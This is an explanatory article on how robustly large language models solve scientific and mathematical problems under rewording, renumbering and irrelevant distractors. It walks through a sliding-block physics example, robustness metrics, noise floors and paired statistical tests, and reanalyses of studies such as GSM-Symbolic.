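# How robust is multi-step reasoning in large language models when scientific and mathematical problems are reworded or altered?

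## What does it mean for reasoning to be robust?

Robustness is the degree to which a large language model still answers correctly when someone alters a problem it can solve. These models, which run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are now strong at mathematics. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* But most tests pose each problem in only one wording, so we can't tell from a high score whether the model would have solved the same problems with different names, different numbers or an unnecessary sentence added.

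A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes it as a function that takes a passage of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again on the longer text. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it gives high probability to the text in a very large collection. Nothing in this procedure enforces logic, and Højer argues that when a model's output follows the rules of inference, it reproduces regularities of the training data.

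In 2022, researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt included worked examples, or just the instruction to think step by step. The intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer are called its chain of thought. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also trained models to write long chains of thought without being told to, and these are called reasoning models.

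In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) offer an analogy for why writing helps. A person has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but their memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add only one word to the board in each interval. They can still solve long problems if they leave intermediate results on the board. A language model is in much the same position. Each run does a limited amount of computation, and only the text carries over to the next run, which can continue from any partial results written there.

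### One problem and its variants

A piece of school physics is enough to show most of what researchers do to test problems. A block slides from rest down a frictionless slope, 5 m long and inclined at 30 degrees, and then across a level floor with friction coefficient 0.25. How far along the floor does it travel before it stops? (The block loses no speed at the foot of the slope.)

The block descends a height h = 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 m, so gravity gives it an energy of mgh, where m is its mass and g is the strength of gravity. Friction on the floor removes μmg of energy for every metre travelled, where μ is the friction coefficient. The block stops at the distance d where μmgd = mgh. Mass and gravity cancel, which gives d = h/μ = 2.5/0.25 = 10 m. For a slope of length L and angle θ, the general formula is d = L sin θ / μ.

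A changed version of a problem is a variant. The change is superficial if the method of solution stays as it was, which is true of all five variants here:

| Change | The problem after the change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | A crate slides from rest down a frictionless ramp, 5 m long and inclined at 30 degrees, then across a level deck with friction coefficient 0.25. How far along the deck does it travel? | 10 m |
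| Renumbered | As the original, with a slope 8 m long. | 16 m |
| Reordered | A level floor has friction coefficient 0.25. How far along it does a block travel if it comes off a frictionless slope, inclined at 30 degrees and 5 m long, on which it started from rest? | 10 m |
| Reframed | A depot plans a frictionless parcel chute, 5 m long and inclined at 30 degrees, that ends on a level floor with friction coefficient 0.25. Parcels start from rest. How much clear floor does one need to stop? | 10 m |
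| Padded | As the original, with the added sentence: "The block has a mass of 3 kg and the room is at 18 °C." | 10 m |

The sentence added in the padded version is a distractor, a true but irrelevant statement. The temperature is clearly irrelevant, but the mass is more likely to mislead because many mechanics problems require one.

Each of these changes comes in degrees. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rename the symbols in competition problems in four ways, using descriptive words, unrelated nouns, misleading words and garbled strings. In a problem about the best proportions for a buoy, the misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea". In the slope example, the equivalent would be to call the slope's length "height". *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) keeps the quantities fixed and varies only how the problem writes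 them, much as one might write 1/4 for 0.25. Researchers can also change the values themselves. *ABench-Physics* (2025) includes 100 physics questions with software that alters their numerical constants to produce new variants, so a memorised answer doesn't help.

Researchers also vary a problem's length and setting. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) expand a problem with needless clarification, cut it to its essentials, or present it as an exam question or a business task. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) adds misspellings and disrupted formatting, and distinguishes between adding a few irrelevant sentences and adding a large amount of on-topic material that the solution does not need. She grades most of these changes on five levels, which for paraphrasing, for example,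 run from light to aggressive.

### Changes that alter the problem

Giving the slope the same friction coefficient as the floor barely changes the wording, but the answer drops to about 5.7 m. Friction on the slope depends on how hard the block presses against it, which brings in a factor of cos θ. Over the whole slope, friction removes as much energy as it would over 5 × cos 30° = 4.33 m of floor, so the stopping distance is 10 − 4.33 = 5.67 m. A solver who applies the old formula wrongly gets 10 m.

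This failure, in which the answer should have changed but did not, is the opposite of getting a problem wrong because a name changed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), separates edits that preserve a problem's logic, such as renaming characters or reordering parallel premises, from small alterations that change the logic needed to solve it. The number of edited words does not indicate which kind of edit was made. The parcel version has a new setting and a reworded question, but its answer is still 10 m, while adding a single clause about friction on the slope makes a new step necessary.

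A plan-preserving rewrite falls between the two. It has a new setting and a new answer, but the same sequence of ideas still solves it. For example, the slope could become a frictionless bowl in the shape of a quarter circle, 2 m in radius, with the block released from the rim. The height now comes from the radius rather than from a sine, but the plan is the same: find the height lost, equate the potential energy lost with the work done against friction, and solve for distance. The answer is 2/0.25 = 8 m. Hao and colleagues build such rewrites for university-level mathematics. One of their original problems describes a buoy made of a cylinder with a cone at each end and asks for the proportions that give the largest volume for a fixed surface area. The rewrite keeps only one cone, half as tall, and changes the rule for which surfaces count. The best ratio of height to radius changes from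 2√5/5, or about 0.89, to the root of a cubic equation, about 1.55. The same five steps solve both versions: express surface area and volume in terms of height and radius, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the endpoints, and report the ratio. A solver who succeeds on the original but fails on the rewrite may not have transferred the plan, or may have made a mistake in the harder algebra, so the test must be designed to distinguish these two explanations.

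Other changes make the problem unanswerable. If the problem omits the floor's friction coefficient or gives a slope a negative length, the right response is to point that out. Golsefid includes a family of such unanswerable questions. The changes in her other six families should not affect the answer.

One of those six is debatable. It adds conflicting directives to the end of the problem, from a mild suggestion to an explicit order to disregard something, and the original answer always counts as correct. But a user who ends a question with "disregard the friction" may well want a different problem solved. De Zarzà and colleagues face a similar difficulty with contrastive versions, which set the problem beside an alternative scenario or a common misconception. They list these among their meaning-preserving changes but concede that they do not strictly preserve meaning. Someone has to judge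 whether a change is superficial before the model's answers can be used as evidence for or against its robustness.

### A definition

De Zarzà and colleagues formalize the requirement for changes that preserve a problem's meaning. Let p be a problem, τ(p) its changed version, and M(p) model M's solution, which consists of a series of steps and a final answer. The model is perfectly invariant under the change if M(p) ≡ M(τ(p)) for every problem p, where ≡ means the two solutions have the same meaning.

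Equivalent solutions can use different steps. The 10 m can also be calculated from speed. With g = 9.8 m/s², the block reaches the floor at 7 m/s and friction slows it by 2.45 m/s every second, so it slides 7² / (2 × 2.45) = 10 m. A model that uses energy for the block and speed for the crate is no less robust for switching methods.

Højer proposes a stricter test, in which a logic-preserving change should shift the model's probability distribution over next tokens by no more than a small amount ε. He adds a second condition because a model could be steady and still illogical. Wherever a rule of logic leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ small. The first condition is too strict if taken literally. If a problem is reworded so that a block becomes a crate, "crate" should become a more likely next word than "block", while the solution should stay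 the same.

When a problem's numbers are changed, the answer must change by the right amount. In CheckList, a scheme for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, an invariance test checks that the output stays the same, and a directional-expectation test checks that it changes in a particular way. Both are forms of what software engineers call metamorphic testing, which checks the relation between two outputs and so works even when nobody knows the correct one. For example, a tester can check that doubling the length of the slope doubles the stopping distance without knowing the correct distance.

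Satisfying such relations is not enough. A model that answers 5 m for the 5 m slope and 10 m for a 10 m slope passes the doubling test, but both answers are wrong because the correct distances are 10 m and 20 m. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* therefore reports both correctness and invariance, and counts consistent but wrong answers separately. From here on, robustness requires correctness across the variants and concerns problems that the model can solve in the first place. Song and colleagues likewise distinguish plain failure from performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable.

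*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls invariance to surface changes a critical attribute of robust reasoning, arguing that a model that truly understands the concepts should withstand such changes. But failing this test does not necessarily mean that a model does not reason. Psychologists have documented for decades that people also respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions of the same choice, and few would conclude that people cannot reason. A loss of robustness is evidence about how much to rely on a solver, but how the solver works internally is a separate question.

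### Form, spread and faithfulness

Discussions of fragile reasoning often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a model's answers change when a problem is reworded. A model that gives 10 m for the block and 12 m for the parcel supports this claim, provided the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs on the same question.

An error in one step can also spread to later ones. Suppose a model takes the cosine of 30 degrees where it needs the sine. The height comes out as 4.33 m, and even if every later line is faultless, the final answer is wrong, at 17.3 m. A wrong number on the whiteboard is a wrong input to everything after it, but the original problem is still on the board, so a later step can recompute the height. To test whether errors spread, researchers leave the problem unchanged and alter the steps. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) starts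 from a correct chain r₁, r₂, …, rₙ and corrupts it in one of five ways: an arithmetic error, a faulty unit conversion, sycophancy (deference to what someone else asserts), skipped steps or superfluous ones. The model then continues from the corrupted chain, and the paper measures whether its final answer is still correct.

The remaining claim is that the written steps may not determine the answer in the way a reader would suppose. Levy and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces the reader, from a faithful one, which reflects the process that produced the answer. They illustrate this with a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, deriving each number from those before it. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtract 10 whenever it reads a number back, and correctly report 42. It needs these intermediate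 steps to reach the answer, but they are false as ordinary arithmetic. Even the first program writes only the results, not the rule that connects them.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam et al., 2026) found that further training raised the accuracy of a model's solutions without making its written steps any more valid. Levy and colleagues go further and state without qualification that the steps are not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite support only the narrower claim that the steps are not reliably faithful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would, and he attributed earlier critical results from Apple to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement for the newest models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the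 raw chains of thought.

Claims about spread and faithfulness are also hard to test separately. If a model's answer does not depend on its written steps, an error that researchers plant in those steps will not affect the answer, and the model will look as robust as one that found and corrected the error. A good score after a planted error is therefore ambiguous unless researchers also examine how the model reached its answers.

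### Why scientists need robust reasoning

These weaknesses matter more in scientific work than in an examination. A researcher has no answer key, and states a problem in the notation of a particular field, with the facts in arbitrary order and usually more of them than the solution requires. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that one wants "the right answer for the right reason" in order to trust these systems. She also gave the best counterexample, AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which biologists use although nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on. Bubeck likewise thinks it more productive to ask what the models can do. That attitude is reasonable when an answer is easy to check, as when a program either runs or fails, or when proof-checking software can go through a proof line by line. It is less reasonable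 for an estimate in the middle of a long derivation, where checking the number may take as much work as producing it, and where the researcher has usually seen the model's answer to only one wording of the question.

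## How is a loss of robustness measured, and when is it real?

Researchers measure a loss of robustness by giving a model the same problems in two or more versions and comparing the results. Suppose a model attempts 200 problems and then one variant of each:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 135 | 25 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 25 |

The model solves 160 of the 200 original problems (80%) and 150 of the variants (75%). It fails the variants of 25 problems it had solved and solves the variants of 15 it had failed. The loss could accurately be reported as 5 percentage points, as 16% of the problems it had solved, or as the 32.5% of problems where it failed at least one version.

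### Four measures

There are N problems, and version 0 of each is the original. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model solves version j of problem i, and 0 if it does not. Aⱼ is the model's accuracy on version j, and pᵢ is the chance that it solves problem i on a single run.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy drop | A₀ − mean of A₁, A₂, … | 5 points |
| Worst-case accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ yᵢⱼ | 67.5% |
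| Share of solved problems lost on variant j | Σᵢ yᵢ₀(1 − yᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ yᵢ₀ | 15.6% |
| Chance of being right on all k tries | (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ | needs repeated runs |

Gains cancel losses in the average drop. Worst-case accuracy counts a problem only if the model solves every version of it, so adding variants can lower it but never raise it. Some papers, such as *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), instead report the lowest accuracy on any one kind of change. If five kinds of change each make a model newly fail a different 5% of the problems, this lowest accuracy falls by 5 points, while the worst-case accuracy in the table falls by 25.

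Studies also use different denominators when they calculate the loss. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of logic problems, reports a "hidden defect rate" of 16.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, meaning that the model lost 16.5% of all problems. It had solved 73.3% of the originals, so it lost 22.5% of the problems it could apparently solve.

### The noise floor

Software picks each token partly at random, so a model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. A model that solves each of the 200 problems with probability 0.8 gets about 160 right on the first run. On a second run with the same questions, it fails about 32 of those 160 and solves about 32 of the 40 it missed. Its score is still about 80%, but counting only the problems it solved the first time would show a 20% loss. A variant test has the same bias if it starts from the solved problems and never reruns the originals.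 The 15.6% loss in the example is smaller than the 20% this model would lose with no change to the problems.

With an 80% chance of a correct answer on each run, the same model gets all four runs right on only 0.8⁴ = 41% of problems. Its worst-case accuracy over an original and three harmless variants would also be 41%, so the fair comparison is with the share of problems it gets right on all four runs of the original.

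The height of this floor can't be worked out from an average score alone. A model that always solves 160 of the problems and never solves the other 40 also scores 80%, but it loses no solved problems on a rerun and gets four out of four on 80% of the problems. Real models fall between these extremes. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, ten times on 12,032 exam-style questions, with enough randomness to change about 20% of the scores each time. The score never changed on 5,604 questions but varied on the rest, which is why pᵢ has to be estimated for each problem.

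Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token, but results can still vary slightly. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is handling. At temperature zero, Kübler and colleagues found that repeating the same command changed 1.3% of the scores and that switching hardware or software changed up to 2.8%, though overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points. They also cite earlier work in which the accuracy of reasoning models shifted by as much as 9% for the same reason, presumably because one different token early in a long chain of reasoning can change everything after it.

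### A paired test

Whether the 5-point drop in the example is more than noise depends on the 40 problems where the two versions had different results, since the other 160 had the same result on both. Of the 40, 25 were losses and 15 were gains. If the variants were no harder than the originals, each of the 40 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

The chance of 25 or more heads in 40 tosses is 7.7%, or 15% if an equally large imbalance in the other direction also counts. Both are above the usual 5% threshold, so the drop is not statistically significant. This calculation is the exact form of a test Quinn McNemar published in 1947. His original version calculates (25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance.

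A drop that is not significant may still be real. The 95% confidence interval here runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 11. The same 5-point drop would be convincing if it came from 12 losses and 2 gains (two-sided probability 1.3%), or from 100 losses and 60 gains on 800 problems (about 0.2%).

Repeated runs also help distinguish a real drop from noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models at around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if the analysis treats their scores as independent. Pairing the results question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.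 The same arithmetic applies to comparing scores on an original test and its variants, so many published drops of a few points on small tests would need repeated runs to be credible.

A paired test of accuracy can also miss real sensitivity to rewording. If a rewording turns 20 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong, accuracy stays the same. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) therefore applies McNemar's test a second time, to check whether reordering changes more answers than repeated runs do.

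Even when an effect exceeds run-to-run variation, its cause may be something other than the feature the researcher meant to test. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed almost as many answers, 14.1%, so the first figure is not good evidence of sensitivity to gender. They then re-examined an earlier clinical study with two Llama models. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 showed effects beyond sampling noise, but 12 of those effects were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed the same share of the text.

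It is important to compare edits of the same size. In one task, harmless paraphrases changed 6% of the answers when they altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60% of it. To show that the block's mass, rather than the added length, misleads a model in the padded slope problem, a tester would need to compare adding the mass with adding something else of the same length.

### Drops with other causes

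Averaging over more problems, wordings and reruns shrinks the error that each of these contributes, but it does not reduce error from the scoring method (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026).

A model may fail on a variant because the variant is harder. Changing the angle of the slope from 30 to 37 degrees keeps the method the same, but the sine changes from exactly 0.5 to about 0.602, and the answer from 10 m to about 12.04 m. A model that fails there may have understood the physics and made a mistake in the multiplication. The variant may also have a different meaning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a premise, "My car has four wheels", and a conclusion, "I own a car". If "car" is replaced with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, so a model that changes its answer is reasoning correctly.

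Answer keys can be wrong, and altering problems creates more chances for error because software often calculates the new answers. If a program adds friction to the slope but keeps the old formula, its key will list 10 m instead of the correct 5.67 m. A model that accounts for the friction will then score lower on that problem than one that ignores it.

Limits on output length can also make a model look less robust than it is. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may write. A padded problem can lead to a longer chain of thought, and if the chain hits the cap before the final answer, the software records a failure, even if the model was close to the solution. Counting unfinished answers separately and rerunning them with a higher cap shows how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the cap.

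Refusals can make a model look less robust or more robust than it is. A model that declines to answer a chemistry variant because it mentions a toxic substance has not made a reasoning error, but most scoring scripts would mark it wrong. If the measure is stability, refusals can instead raise a model's score, since ten identical refusals are perfectly consistent. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) avoids this by recording the variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers.

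Graders also make mistakes. When Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.3 70B, it scored close to zero on a set of hard mathematics problems because of a mismatch in how the software extracted its answers, so they dropped that set for this model. A grader that compares strings of text may reject "ten metres" when the key says "10 m". A grader that measures the similarity of whole solutions may accept a wrong answer, because two derivations of the stopping distance can share nearly every word but end in 10 m and 12 m.

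Even a simple agreement score depends on how missing answers are counted. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, pose each problem in seven rewordings and calculate the share of the 21 pairs of responses that give the same answer. On one competition problem with the correct answer E, the small model Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times, and the software could not extract an answer from the other two responses. The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, so the agreement is 4/21, or 19%. Leaving out the two missing answers would raise it to 4/10, or 40%. Three of the four matching pairs agree on the wrong answer, A.

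### Testing without an answer key

Metamorphic testing, the method behind the check that doubling the slope doubles the stopping distance, uses agreement of this sort deliberately. The tester specifies a relation between two inputs, x and x′, and the relation that must then hold between the outputs:

R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′))

If the inputs satisfy their relation but the outputs do not satisfy theirs, at least one answer is wrong, although the test does not show which one. Software can generate as many of these tests as the budget allows.

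Zhou and colleagues use the laws of formal logic to reword problems. For example, "All birds can fly" is equivalent to "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and given that Tweety is a bird, either one implies that Tweety can fly. They first rewrite each problem in logical symbols, where the equivalence is guaranteed, and a language model then translates the result into English. They tested six models on 3,091 pairs of problems, using 20 kinds of rewriting, and the models gave inconsistent answers to 21% to 29% of the pairs. Bad translations explain little of this, since an audit of 360 reported inconsistencies found five false alarms.

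Some of a measured loss may be run-to-run variation. The study set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. It also had an answer key, and its figures for GPT-5.2 allow a further check. The model was right on both versions in 56.8% of pairs, gave the same wrong answer to both in 16.4%, and was inconsistent in 26.8%. Losses, where the model was right on the original but wrong on the rewritten version, account for 16.5 points of the 26.8, which leaves at most 10.3 for gains, the reverse case. Noise alone would produce equal numbers of losses and gains on average, so the rewriting lowered the model's accuracy by at least 6 points. GPT-5.2 and the other five models are no longer among the strongest, but the same calculation would work for any model.

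The 16.4% are errors the method cannot detect. Of the pairs on which GPT-5.2 was consistent, 22% were consistently wrong. A model can apply a mistaken belief as consistently as a correct one, so a model that always uses the cosine where the slope problem needs the sine still passes the doubling test. A second relation would expose this error, because the block should go farther on a steeper slope of the same length, but the cosine formula predicts that it stops sooner. Several independent relations are harder to satisfy by accident, but confirming that the model is right still requires a correct answer from another source.

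### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Some recent studies divide up the variation in a model's scores to find out how much wording contributes. Romanou and colleagues use this formula, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Var(Y) = variance between problems of their average scores + average variance within a problem across its wordings

The second term made up about half of the total for most of the open-weight models the researchers tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each version once and could not separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. For the imaginary model that solves every problem with probability 0.8, all of the variance lies within problems, so the formula would attribute all of it to wording even if wording had no effect.

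A large share can also amount to little when the total is small. Across six multiple-choice tests, paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points, while the most damaging of the word-level changes, such as typos or misplaced spaces, lowered it by 6.5. GPT-5 lost 5.7 and 9.3 points respectively, but it ran with minimal reasoning, and both models had to answer with a single letter. These results therefore provide little evidence about long chains of thought.

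Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, remove run-to-run variation by reading off which answer letter the model considers most probable. They gave 15 small open-weight models 2,365 school science questions under 32 prompts, which combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either no worked examples or two. They then split the variance of the 32 scores. Four of the models show how different the results can be:

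| Model | Gap between best and worst prompt | Wording | Option order | Number of examples | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 8 points | 71% | 1% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26 points | 19% | 0% | 73% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 points | 9% | 46% | 26% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 points | 29% | 0% | 41% | 29% |

The residual comes from the three factors acting in combination. This effect was large in Llama-3.2-3B. With one of the four wordings, adding two worked examples to the prompt cut its accuracy from 88% to 37%, but it scored 90% when Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation. Most of the apparent weakness in answering science questions was therefore a reaction to formatting. The percentage breakdown hardly matters for Qwen2.5-7B, because all 32 scores lie within about a point of each other and the estimate for option order could be anywhere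 from 10% to 75%.

Researchers disagree about whether the kind of change matters. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) finds that particular choices, such as replacing spaces with tabs, have only minor effects, and it treats different changes as largely interchangeable sources of noise. In *Brittlebench*, however, typos and paraphrases affect Claude Opus 4.5 by different amounts, which suggests that the kind of change does matter, at least for that model.

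*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeats its runs, attributes only about 1% of the variance to repetition and leaves about a quarter unexplained. The 1% covers only shifts in the average score of a whole run, so it doesn't show that run-to-run variation is negligible. If a model solves a different 160 problems each time, its average score stays the same, and its changes on individual problems are counted in the unexplained quarter.

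Li and Ni calculate how reliably a single prompt identifies which questions are hard for a given model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. No model scored above 0.65. When results were averaged over all 32 prompts, every model that did better than guessing scored at least 0.85. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model could solve the original problem, so a later failure on a variant is also weak evidence that it lost the ability.

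## What happens when a mathematics problem is renamed, renumbered or padded?

Researchers first systematically altered school mathematics problems, which mostly have a single numerical answer and are easy to vary with software. Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 word problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### One irrelevant sentence

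Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, chose 100 GSM8K problems and added an irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence mentions a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. With it included, OpenAI's Codex answered $96, $960 or $192, depending on the style of solution the prompt asked for. It reached $960 by applying the neighbour's ten-month schedule to Maria.

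The irrelevant sentences added to the problems differed in topic, in whether they mentioned someone connected to the characters, and in whether their numbers were similar in size to those in the original problem. After seeing one worked example, Codex wrote out its steps and solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of a sample of 4,000 variants. It solved every variant of only 6% of the problems.

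Both comparisons exaggerate the drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues picked problems that at least one of their prompts had solved, so the 95% includes some lucky successes. On a wider set of GSM8K problems, the same prompt solved 60%. The 6% counts a problem as solved only if the model gets all of its roughly 40 variants right, and even a model with a 95% chance on each variant would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

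Comparing different kinds of distractor avoids both difficulties. Codex solved 81% of the variants when the added sentence was off the topic, such as a remark about someone's shoe size, but 63% when it was on the topic. The size of the number in the added sentence made less difference. Codex solved 70% when it was similar to the numbers in the original problem and 75% when it was not. Codex did worse when the added sentence looked as though it belonged, so the length of the problem was not the main trouble.

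Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on the padded problems from 72% to 78%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88%. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

### Templates

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) renumbered problems on a larger scale in *GSM-Symbolic*, turning 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. They marked the names and numbers in each question as variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. Software filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 tests of 100 problems each. The researchers, most of them at Apple, checked ten versions of every template by hand and then tested 25 models, mostly small open-weight ones.

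The scores varied from one set of 100 problems to the next. The best and worst scores of Google's Gemma2-9B were more than 12 points apart, and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15. Most models also scored lower on average than on the 100 original problems. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

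They also added conditions that do change the calculation, such as a discount on phone bills above $10. With two such conditions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.0%, but these problems take more steps, so any fallible solver would probably do worse.

The distractor test had much larger effects. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. These are scores for five of the models:

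| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With a distractor as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues then included in the prompt eight versions of the same question with worked solutions, using different numbers and no distractor. Several models did no better, although some weaker ones improved considerably.

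### Which of these claims survive?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores and argued that the spread is unsurprising. If a model solves each problem with probability p, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)) points, which is 4.1 points at Gemma2-9B's average of 79.1%. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, and the best and worst of 50 scores that vary by this much will usually be about 13 points apart.

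The spread is still somewhat informative. A model that always solved the same 79 problems would score 79 on every set. If Gemma2-9B had an equal chance of solving every problem, its variance would be 16.5. Its actual variance is about 9, so roughly half of the variation in its results is between versions of the same problem. Little of this can be run-to-run variation, because the model ran at temperature zero. In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues say that someone who truly understands a question should get all of its versions right. Ivanova and colleagues answer that people make arithmetic slips too, and that a slip is not a failure of reasoning.

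The evidence for a fall in average scores is weaker. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant difference for only 4 of the 25 models, and one of those, Llama3-8B, did better on the variants. The results for Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, another of the four, may come from a copying error. In the table of scores, the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model have the same average on the variants, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 and 17 points. Without these two results, the only significant differences are drops for Phi-2 and an early Mistral model.

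Taken together, the models show weak evidence of a decline. When Ivanova and colleagues selected the largest recent model from each of seven families, the drop was just significant (p = 0.047). When they selected the smallest model from each family, the drop was not significant (p = 0.078). Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported significant drops for most models, but their test treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact rather than as an estimate. They accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

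Some of the decline may come from harder arithmetic. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't reproduce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues estimated from addition tests that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points, even if it set up every sum correctly. The model's average drop over all the templates was 5.9 points.

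In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open-weight models, which gave them better data because they could compare each problem with its own variants. Performance changed significantly for 8 of the 20. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this made the effect non-significant in 4 of the 8. The performance of Microsoft's Phi-2 fell less when it could write a Python program to do the calculation, which suggests that its difficulty was mainly arithmetic. For 5 of the 8 models, the drop was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

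For two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than reliance on patterns from the training data. They tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. New numbers sometimes hurt the performance of models of that size and generation, but the results do not support a general conclusion that language models cannot reason.

All 25 models did significantly worse when a problem included an irrelevant clause than on the originals. This result still holds, because drops of 20 to 60 points are far too big for the larger numbers in the problems to explain. Ivanova and colleagues call it the most interesting part of the study and suggest repeating the test with a warning that some information may be irrelevant, much as Shi and colleagues had done.

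The exact size of the drop is less certain, because not all of the added clauses are clearly irrelevant. One question gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer key has $90 − $30 = $60, with no adjustment for the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is the wrong difference in what the customer paid, but a person might also read the "if" as an instruction to allow for the donation. In a clearer example, a question lists today's prices, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave $261.90.

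### Later tests of wording and distractors

Training models to reason at length did not immediately solve the problem. *CatAttack* (2025) found that irrelevant sentences also raise error rates in reasoning models. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generated school problems from graphs of quantities, so the researchers knew exactly which facts each solution needed and could add a controlled number of distractors. Irrelevant facts led models to choose wrong solution paths and make more arithmetic errors.

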